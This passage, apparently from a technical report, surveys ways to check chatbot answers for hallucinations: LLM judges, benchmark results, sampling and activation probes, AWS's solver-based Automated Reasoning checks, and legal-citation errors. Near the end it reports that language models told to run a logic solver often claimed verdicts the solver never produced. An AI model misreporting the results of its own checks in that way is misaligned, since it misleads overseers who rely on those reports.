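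The test answers are also old. HaluEval's answers come from ChatGPT, and RAGTruth's come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out that HaluEval's makers told the model to write wrong answers, although Sinha calls these errors real hallucinations. Errors written on instruction seem to leave traces that a detector can learn to recognise. A small model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for detection reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally.

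Chen and colleagues built a harder test, *TRIVIA+*, with sources of up to 94,000 characters and answers from three models, the largest of which was released in 2024. Used as a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, but 40% of its flags were false alarms. Labeling errors may account for some of the judge's apparent mistakes. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers combined up to six votes per sample.

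More recent checkers are compared on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of eleven datasets with human labels. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which averages how often a checker accepts supported claims and how often it rejects unsupported ones. Random guessing scores 50. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.6 for Qwen3-32B, an open model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published system had reached 79.45 by November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, combines three models and scored 79.51. The difference between the top two is too small to be meaningful, and the gain over Qwen3-32B is modest.

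The results below are restated as wrong approvals and false alarms. The false alarm rates for Chen and colleagues are calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy, and the LLM-AggreFact rates are averages over the eleven datasets.

| Check | Test set | Source | Wrong approvals, share of false statements | False alarms, share of correct statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and entailment combined | RAGTruth | Sinha | 5.5% | 88% |
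| Similarity and entailment combined | HaluEval | Sinha | 5.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | HaluEval | Sinha | 33% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | RAGTruth | Chen and colleagues | 14% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | TRIVIA+ | Chen and colleagues | 18% | 29% |
| Unnamed frontier model as judge | LLM-AggreFact, 2,992 claims | Hobbs and Hinson | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| GauntletScore | LLM-AggreFact, 29,320 claims | Hobbs and Hinson | 22.8% | 18.1% |

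Of the eleven datasets, AggreFact-CNN most resembles the refund problem. Its news summaries are mostly right but may have one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. One of the models in GauntletScore caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries when it checked each summary as a whole. The full system caught 33, often because it checked the sentences separately, but it still missed 24.

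Two checkers can have almost the same balanced accuracy but differ a lot in how many unsupported claims they approve. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8 and Jev's was 73.3. But Astra approved 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Jev approved 46. Astra also wrongly rejected 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, 187 times as much as Jev, which cost about five cents. Even so, Astra's cost is less than a cent per claim, which is little compared with the cost of one wrongly promised refund.

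The researchers told Astra not to write out any reasoning, and at the low effort setting it mostly did no internal reasoning either. Raising the effort setting under the same instruction improved its score by only 0.3 points. Prompting Astra to reason might work better, but they did not test this.

### Weaknesses of LLM judges

A judge from the same model family as the answering model may make the same mistakes. If both tend to default to the refund rules most airlines use, the judge may approve the answer for the same reason the first model wrote it. Researchers therefore often choose a judge from a different family. *AgentLTL* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge because none of the agents it evaluated ran on that model.

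Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity misjudged the same 4% to 13% of items, depending on the type of hallucination. They shared the most errors on the types where decision models were weakest, so a second judge helped least on those types.

Small changes to a judge's prompt can reduce wrong approvals but increase false alarms, or the reverse. When Chen and colleagues used an automatic optimiser on their judge's prompt, the judge caught 96% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth instead of 86%, but only 37% of its flags were correct, down from 48%. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often rejected claims because of rounded numbers, so the researchers told it to allow minor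 rounding. A bank could not safely do the same, because rounding 4.5% to 5% would give a customer the wrong price.

The same prompt can also work differently on different models. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 caught many hallucinations but raised many false alarms, whereas Llama 3.3 70B flagged more cautiously. A deployer that changes its judge model therefore has to test the prompt again.

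Every method does worse on long sources. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 score was 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for sources over 5,000, while the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. This is a reason to give the judge the governing clause with its exceptions and definitions rather than the whole handbook.

Verdicts also vary between judges and between runs. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports low agreement between its automatic judges and treats their labels as measurements rather than the truth. AgentLTL averages five verdicts from the same judge, which evens out random variation but doesn't correct the error if the judge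 misreads a clause every time.

### Voting and required quotations

If three judges each approve 14% of false claims and their errors are independent, a majority would approve about 5% of false claims, and all three would approve only 0.3%. But if each judge also flags 20% of correct claims, requiring all three to approve would block about 49% of correct claims. The gain is smaller when judges tend to make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes are identical, the panel still approves 14% of false claims. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that once unreliable judges form a majority, no method of combining the judges' scores can recover the right answer without further assumptions.

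GauntletScore's voting rule counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. This reduces false alarms but lets more errors through than using the system's strictest model alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system was not measurably more accurate than that model. Hobbs and Hinson chose the rule because reviewers who see too many false alarms learn to ignore the checker. A deployer more worried about liability than false alarms would reverse the rule and release an answer only when the models agree that the source supports it.

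One result suggests that this can work for part of the traffic. When two decision models from different companies both classified a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. But this happened for only 5,911 of the 29,320 claims, and nearly four fifths of all the claims in the test were in fact supported.

Another remedy is to make the judge copy the sentence it relies on. Ordinary code can then confirm that the sentence is in the source. For the refund claim, the judge would have to put "before they travel" next to "after they travel", which makes the conflict hard to miss for the judge or a reviewer. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* provides some indirect evidence for this approach. Tying the verdict to database queries forced an explicit check of the evidence and gave a better balance between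 missed hallucinations and false alarms with every model tested, though models that were weaker at writing queries gained less.

An LLM judge can quote the source accurately but choose the wrong passage. It might quote "within 90 days" and overlook the sentence about travel, and it cannot quote an exception that the search did not find. Quotations make a verdict easier to audit, but they don't prove it the way a solver working on a formal policy model can.

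### Signals that need no source

Some methods try to detect hallucinations from the model's behaviour alone. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree with the original. The idea is that answers are more consistent when the model has learned the relevant facts than when it is making something up.

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses fewer model calls. It picks out the key facts in an answer, turns each into a question and puts the questions to a model. In the paper's example, the original answer has Argentina winning the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, while the second answer gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the years. It then checks whether the model assigned a clearly higher probability to the words it produced than to the alternatives.

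Semantic entropy expresses disagreement as a number. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, and the entropy is

*H* = − Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

Suppose a model answers "How many days do I have to claim?" ten times, giving 90 days five times, 30 days three times and 60 days twice. The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits, so a system with a threshold of 1 bit would flag the answer. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.

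If the model answers ten times that customers can claim the reduced fare after they travel, the entropy is again 0, the same as for a correct rule that the model recalls reliably. The method measures whether the model's answers are consistent, and a model can give the same invented rule every time. Cursor's support bot, for example, sent the same false device limit to several customers. A model may also repeat an error because the search keeps returning the same outdated page, or because training has strengthened its recall of a false statement, as Atmakuru and Goyal found.

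*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, meaning a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random correct answer 79% of the time. It reports that sampling methods require 5 to 20 extra answers per question. These methods can do much worse when the answers come from documents. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the sampling method SelfCheckGPT caught about 94% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth, but nearly four out of five of its flags were false alarms.

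A probe instead uses the model's activations, the internal values it produces as it processes text. The probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which activation patterns accompany false statements. The same survey of methods cites an AUROC of 0.96 for one early probe. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, a critic that uses internal states reached 0.97 on familiar data and 0.93 on new data, while sampling methods performed worse than simple word matching.

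Most commercial models don't give customers access to their activations. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) gets around this by passing the answer through an open-weight model and reading that model's activations instead. According to the paper, hallucination depends on how well the answer matches the source, whichever model wrote it. The probe therefore still needs the source.

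A probe without access to the source can miss the same errors as sampling. If a model learned a false rule in training, or was given one on an outdated page, its activations may look like those of ordinary recall. If the airline changed its refund rule this morning, neither the activations nor the samples can reveal that the answer is now wrong, because the new rule isn't in the model's training data or prompt.

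## Checking answers against policies translated into formal logic

A refund rule with a deadline, a form and an exception is already close to a logic problem. If a deployer rewrites it as a formal policy model, a set of variables and logical rules, a program can check whether an answer follows from them. Building the model takes far more work than sending a passage to an LLM judge, but the final comparison is exact.

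Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this method as Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how ARc works and compares it with other checks. All but one of the authors work for AWS. The *Accepted Papers* list for CAV 2026, a conference on computer-aided verification, includes the paper under industrial experience reports and case studies.

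### From a document to variables and rules

ARc builds the formal policy model before any customer asks a question. It cuts the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. For the airline's policy on reduced fares, the variables might be:

- *claimAfterTravel*: whether the customer claims after the trip (true or false)
- *daysSinceIssue*: the days between the ticket's date of issue and the claim (a number)
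- *formCompleted*: whether the customer has completed the refund form (true or false)
- *getsReducedFare*: whether the customer gets the reduced fare (true or false)

Three rules then connect them:

1. If *claimAfterTravel*, then not *getsReducedFare*.
2. If *daysSinceIssue* > 90, then not *getsReducedFare*.
3. If *formCompleted*, and *daysSinceIssue* ≤ 90, and not *claimAfterTravel*, then *getsReducedFare*.

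ARc writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard logic language that puts the operator first, so rule 1 becomes (=> claimAfterTravel (not getsReducedFare)). If the language model writes a malformed rule, ARc sends it the error message and prompts it to fix the rule.

Because the model works passage by passage, it may give one concept two names. ARc compares the variables' embeddings and merges those with a high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is poor at distinguishing "before" from "after", so merged variables need careful review. If ARc merged the days since issue with the days since travel, every later check would count the deadline from the wrong date.

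People can then vet the model. An automatic check lists unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules as logic or as English sentences, which ARc produces from templates so that no language model can introduce errors. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have ARc generate scenarios from the rules. If rule 1 were missing, ARc could generate a scenario in which a customer claims after the trip and still gets the fare, and a reviewer who knew the policy would notice the gap. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which demonstrates the service on a mortgage policy, recommends starting with the generated scenarios unless the reviewer is an expert in logic.

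Reading every rule is realistic only for short policies. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from one 274-page document. AWS has since automated some of the refinement, but *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) still warns that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

### From an answer to premises and a conclusion

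When the chatbot drafts an answer, ARc translates the question and answer into pairs. Each pair has premises *P*, the facts about the customer, and a conclusion *C*, what supposedly follows for that customer. "You have already travelled, but you still get the reduced fare" becomes:

- *P*: *claimAfterTravel*
- *C*: *getsReducedFare*

The pair keeps the condition attached to the promise, so the check can't approve the two separately.

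Language models do this translation and can get it wrong, so ARc has three of them translate the same text. It then compares the translations by their logic, so differences in wording don't matter. The confidence in a pair is the share of translations that entail "if *P*, then *C*" without ruling out *P*. If two translations imply that the customer gets the fare and one implies the opposite, the majority reading scores 2/3 and the other 1/3. By default ARc requires 3/3 and reports anything lower as ambiguous. The three models can still all make the same mistake, as can panels of LLM judges.

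### The solver's verdicts

ARc tests each pair with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. The solver either gives a value for every variable that makes all the statements true or reports that no such values exist.

Let *M* be the formal policy model. The solver first looks for a case in which *M* and *P* are true and *C* is false. If there is none, *M* and *P* together entail *C*. The solver then looks for a case in which all three are true. For the false promise about the reduced fare, rule 1 excludes every such case, so the answer contradicts the policy.

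In the table below, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

| Verdict | Condition | Example under the airline's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* ⊨ *C* | "You sent the form before your trip and 20 days after the ticket was issued, so you get the reduced fare." |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | "You have already travelled, but you still get the reduced fare." |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* entail neither *C* nor ¬*C* | "You have not travelled yet, so you get the reduced fare." |
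| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | "Since you got the reduced fare by claiming after your trip, you must have claimed within 90 days." |

ARc tests for Impossible first because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Otherwise, the last answer in the table, which rests on a false premise, could be labeled Valid.

The Satisfiable verdict catches answers that leave out a condition of the policy. For example, the solver rejects "You have not travelled yet, so you get the reduced fare" by finding a customer who has not travelled but doesn't qualify because they claim on day 120.

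ARc can also end without a verdict. It reports TranslationAmbiguous when the translations disagree, NoTranslations when the policy model has no variables for the text, and TooComplex when the text or its translation is too long.

### A wrong answer that looks right

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 each and come in blocks of five. Using credits caps a visitor's discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

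A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it is not enough. Here is the arithmetic for a visitor who buys no credits and one who buys 15.

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash, plus the price of the credits | $32.50 | $23.125 + $9 = $32.125 |
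| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, which is below the limit of half the fee, the visitor gets in with six cents left.

ARc translates the answer into three premises (the visitor is a senior, it is low season, and the budget is $35.40) and the conclusion that the park does not allow entry. Its verdict is Satisfiable rather than Invalid because the premises leave the number of credits open, and it shows one scenario with no credits and one with 15. But "No" is the wrong answer for the visitor, who can choose to buy credits. A deployer therefore has to withhold Satisfiable answers as well as Invalid ones.

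An and colleagues gave the same question to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 as LLM judges, and both approved the answer. Each calculated $35.75 correctly, then rejected using credits because that reduces the discount, without working out the price with credits. Both models date from 2025, and current models may do better.

The example also depends on what the policy means by "final expense", which only the park can decide. Under the paper's reading, the tax applies to what the visitor spends, and the visit with 15 credits costs $35.3375. If the tax applied to the whole admission fee of $38.125, the same visit would cost $35.94, which is over budget. The visitor could still get in by buying 20 credits and using 19, for $34.94. That purchase would cost $34.24 under the paper's reading, less than the option the paper describes. The solver doesn't have to find the cheapest option, because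 one affordable option is enough to disprove the answer.

### Results on policy questions

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, the set of questions about UK government policy pages. Most of its answers are correct, so they created wrong ones by removing conditions, changing yes to no while keeping the conditions, or combining contradictory answers. Of the resulting 563 question-answer pairs, 377 were correct. The other 186 included 14 questions that the source doesn't answer. They ran each check three times on every pair, for 1,689 decisions per check, and nobody vetted the formal policy models.

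ARc's strict setting, which requires all three translations to agree, approved 10 of the 558 wrong answers and 169 of the 1,131 correct ones. The table compares this setting with several other checks, and the last column gives the paper's main measure, "soundness".

| Check | Wrong approvals, share of wrong answers | False alarms, share of correct answers | Wrong answers among those approved | Soundness |
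|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 1.8% | 85.1% | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three LLM judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 67.6% | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 45.0% | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 15.6% | 17.0% | 88.5% |
| LINC | 0.2% | 93.4% | 1.3% | 99.9% |

LINC, an earlier system, also combines a language model with a logic program. It translates the source and the question together each time, so nobody can vet the policy rules in advance. It also generates several translations with one model and decides by a vote over the resulting verdicts, whereas ARc compares the translations themselves. LINC approved only one wrong answer, but it approved just 75 correct ones. It failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with five for ARc.

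Using three translations cut ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Requiring only two of the three translations to agree restored just 22 of those correct approvals and added four wrong ones.

In a separate experiment on an earlier version of the test, the researchers gave three LLM judges ARc's extracted rules instead of the policy document. Wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 out of 519, but the share of correct answers approved also fell, from 29.0% to 24.7%. When the judges had both the rules and the document, wrong approvals rose to 37. The extracted rules may help an ordinary judge, but adding them to its prompt does not necessarily improve its judgments.

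### What the soundness score hides

An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The score for the strict setting is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes every answer that the check withheld, so withholding more answers cannot lower the score, and a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that ARc approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong.

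An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is a reasonable question for an operator, but a chatbot user reading an approved answer cares more about how often approved answers are wrong. The preprint, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), conflated these measures by describing soundness as the probability that content classified as valid is valid, although its formula was the same.

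Soundness also depends on how many wrong answers the check receives. A third of the answers in this test were wrong, a rate that only a very poor chatbot would have. If 5% were wrong and each check's error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 answers, strict ARc would approve about 142 correct ones and one wrong one, while the LLM judge with extended reasoning would approve about 522 correct ones and four wrong ones. Both would exceed the paper's target of 99% soundness, and less than 1% of the answers approved by either would be wrong. ARc would let through fewer errors, but more than three times as many customers would get an answer with the judge.

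The gap between ARc and LLM judges has also narrowed. In the preprint, which used a slightly smaller test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning approved 15.4% of the wrong answers and ARc approved 2.5%. In the later version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 8.8% and ARc approved 1.8%. Sonnet 4.5 approved nearly the same share of correct answers as Sonnet 3.7. That model dates from 2025, so a comparison with current judges might give different results.

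### Amazon's 99% figure

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeats the "up to 99% accuracy" figure ten months later in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

A deployer should not plan on the "up to 99%" accuracy in AWS's 2025 announcement. In the paper's main test, the strict setting recognised 14.9% of correct answers, whereas a buyer would probably take the AWS figure to mean that the service recognises 99%. The setting's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Approving every answer would have scored 67.0%, because two thirds of the answers were correct. Soundness was the strict setting's only result above 99%. The announcement doesn't explain how AWS arrived at its number,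 and "up to" leaves room for a better result on some other policy.

An and colleagues defend the low recall as a deliberate choice. They argue that wrongly telling customers in a regulated industry that they qualify for 0% interest does harm at scale, while low recall means "more deferrals, not more failures", because the system can revise a withheld answer or pass it to a support agent. This is a good argument where a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay. But in this test the strict setting approved only 179 of 1,689 answers, or about 11%, and the rest would have needed revision or a handover.

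### What vetting adds

The main test used policy models that the language model generated without human vetting. To measure the effect of vetting, An and colleagues built two models of Ryanair's refund policy, one unvetted and one revised by a person. They tested both on 62 items, 44 correct and 18 wrong, taken from the policy's sentences and from questions and answers written by people and by a language model.

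Vetting raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 (25% to 45.5%) and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero out of 18. The paper gives the earlier wrong-approval rate as 8.7%, but two out of 18 is 11.1%. With so few wrong items, the true rate after vetting could still be as high as about 15%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the vetted model, because the reviewer had run some of the others while revising it. Even after several hours of work, the check withheld 24 of the correct answers.

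The study is more persuasive about what vetting finds. Ryanair's policy begins with a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section makes exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The language model turned both passages into absolute rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
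- If the airline denied boarding, there is a refund.

When a test answer correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that they were eligible, ARc returned Impossible because no case could satisfy both rules. It also returned the two rules, so the reviewer could see that the general one needed an exception. Some formal languages avoid this conflict. Catala, which programmers use to write statutes as code, lets an exception override a general rule.

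Other problems were in the policy itself. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't state whether they lose that right by taking the flight. It also doesn't state what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. A language model would have to guess, so someone at the airline should decide and then correct the public policy too. Otherwise the check would enforce a reading that customers have never seen.

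### Revising withheld answers

ARc's explanations can also help a language model rewrite an answer. If the draft reads "You have not travelled yet, so you get the reduced fare", the solver can return a counterexample, such as the customer who claims on day 120. The model can then add the missing conditions: "You get the reduced fare if you complete the form before you travel and within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue."

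An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. After three rounds of revision, the share of answers that ARc classed as Valid rose from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, the model turned 83% of answers originally classed as Invalid and 69% of Satisfiable ones into Valid ones, but only 25% of ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. For text that ARc could not translate reliably, changing the policy model worked better than changing the answer.

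The 46% is based on ARc's own judgments rather than human review. Repeated revision also gives a wrong answer several chances to pass the check. On the earlier version of the ConditionalQA test, the researchers repeated the exercise with other checks and allowed up to ten rounds. Three of these checks approved more than 99% of the final answers, including answers to all 14 questions that the source doesn't answer. A panel of three LLM judges approved answers to nine of those 14, and ARc approved an answer to one. ARc approved only 23.6% of the final answers overall, but repeated revision was much less likely to get an unsupported answer past it.

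### What a Valid verdict leaves unchecked

A Valid verdict covers only what the policy model's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check may return Valid.

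The solver also can't contradict an invented rule if the policy model has no variable for it, as when a shop's chatbot offers a loyalty credit and the model has no variable for loyalty credits. ARc may return Valid for a sentence about the return window and NoTranslations for the sentence about the credit. The service only reports its findings and does not block anything, so the deployer's software should then withhold the whole answer, or at least remove the untranslated part.

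The service works only in US English. It checks only complete answers, so a chatbot can't display text as it writes. It accepts up to 50,000 characters of source text at a time, so a deployer has to split longer documents and merge the results. It may time out on exponents, which appear in the formula for compound interest. An and colleagues add that numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and implied time limits are hard to translate without human vetting.

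An and colleagues' test may also overstate or understate how well the method works, because its wrong answers came from mechanical edits, such as removing a condition or flipping a yes to a no. Logic handles these kinds of errors well. An and colleagues acknowledge that real chatbot errors may differ and leave testing on those errors for later.

Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mostly because of the three translations. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, trained a small model to translate faster. Its median time was 4.0 seconds, compared with 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But on FOLIO, a set of general logic problems, the small model's first translation was logically equivalent to the reference for only 44% of problems, and ten attempts raised this to 55%.

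An AI agent's actions may need less translation than its answers, because a request to a software tool already has named fields. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Amazon now uses automated reasoning to block such requests if they violate a company's policies. This could stop an agent from issuing a forbidden refund, but the agent might still promise one in the chat.

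### Whether the logic means what the law says

The solver's proof is reliable only if the policy was translated correctly. A translated rule can be well formed and still mean something different from the policy. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of mathematical statements, which are far more precise than most company policies. It found that 87.2% of one system's translations passed the proof language's own checks, but only 57.7% also preserved the meaning.

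Legal rules usually have no correct formal version to compare a translation with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it.

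This method was tested on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The two versions matched for 44.7% of the traffic rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.3% with GPT-5.2. Repair raised these rates to 85.3% for Claude and 82.7% for GPT-5.2. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the rate reached 90.7% on the traffic rules and 94.7% on the wildlife rules.

A match does not prove that the translation is right, because a condition dropped in the first translation will also be missing from the English version and the second formal version. An entailment classifier flagged about 16% of the matching rules as having drifted from the original text, compared with 29% of the rest. These rates are rough because the classifier is unreliable on legal language, but they suggest that a mismatch is a useful warning sign and that a match is weaker evidence of a correct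 translation.

For 26 rules, at least one model failed with every repair method. Some of these rules combined several conditions with "and" and "or". In others, the English version turned an exception into a positive statement, and the next translation reversed its meaning. Numerical limits that depended on another variable often lost that dependence. Company policies contain many such rules. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule on its own, so their results don't cover exceptions in other sections, like Ryanair's rule on denied boarding.

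Language models can also add rules that the source doesn't contain. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic. One clause required a party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and an obligation that survived the end of the agreement. If an invented rule like this entered a formal policy model, the solver could approve a false answer and supply a proof that is valid but rests on a false premise. Reviewers therefore need to compare the rules with the source text as well as test whether they are consistent.

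Wang and colleagues also asked the models to work from the logic and run the solver themselves. The models often reported a verdict that the solver did not produce when the researchers ran it. This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs. A deployer should therefore have ordinary code run the solver and read its output, as ARc does, and never accept a language model's report that a proof succeeded.

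With all five models, running the solver properly gave less accurate verdicts than the model's own reasoning about the same logic. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations, the solver classified 74.5% of the examples correctly, compared with 83.0% for the model's reasoning. With two of the models, the solver did worse than always choosing the most common label. Faulty code explains part of the solver's lower accuracy. The solver also does not fill gaps that a human reader would fill without noticing.

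That strictness probably also explains some of ARc's false alarms. One agreement covered information disclosed in any form. Most people would conclude that this includes spoken information, but that follows only if speech counts as a form of disclosure, which the clause does not state. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 changed from the original label of supported to undecided. Their two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

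Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle an undecided case, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. A deployer could do the same with Satisfiable verdicts. Once someone with authority over the policy confirms that speech is a form of disclosure, the deployer can add that rule to the formal policy model, and the same question will not cause another false alarm.

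## Checking statements about the law

A company can decide what its own refund policy means, but a legal rule may depend on a statute, a regulation and several court decisions, written by different bodies at different times. A checker has to work out which of them governs.

Checking a statement about the law starts with identifying where it applies. According to the National Association of Realtors, US federal law does not require landlords to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, but many states and cities forbid landlords to refuse tenants for that reason. A checker that compared "landlords may refuse vouchers" with a page on federal law would mark it correct, and a landlord in New York City who acted on it would break the law.

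Whether a legal statement is correct can also depend on the date. In spring 2024, a legal research tool answered that the law can bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, scored this as a hallucination because the appeals court there had struck down the federal ban. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, which made the tool's answer correct.

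Tools can also get the hierarchy of courts wrong. One tool answered that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Tools can also miss exceptions to a general rule, which may be in other statutes or decisions. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model was probably trained on far more text about the general rule than about the exception, so it may follow the general rule even when the search has found the exception.

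### Whether the authority exists, supports the claim and still applies

A checker needs to test separately whether a cited case exists, whether the opinion describes the law as claimed, and whether that law is still in force. Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new section of Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour. The case exists and the opinion describes the new section, but in the same opinion the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. The citation would pass a database lookup, and an LLM judge given only the descriptive passage would probably approve the claim.

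Ordinary code can check whether a cited authority exists by looking up the case name, number, court and date, and it can compare quotations with the source word for word. The lookup matters most for court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes.

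Many people who use AI to write court filings skip this lookup. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker, maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, covers filings that misrepresented real authorities as well as those that cited invented cases. These filings were written for judges rather than customers, but they show how often people skip a simple check.

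**Does the opinion say what the answer claims?** A checker has to distinguish what the court decided from the rest of the opinion. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game Second Life. The opinion contains nearly the same words, but they describe an announcement by the defendant. A similarity score between the answer and the opinion would be high, and only a reader who follows who is speaking would catch the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same fault in the Westlaw and Lexis tools, saying they "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed.

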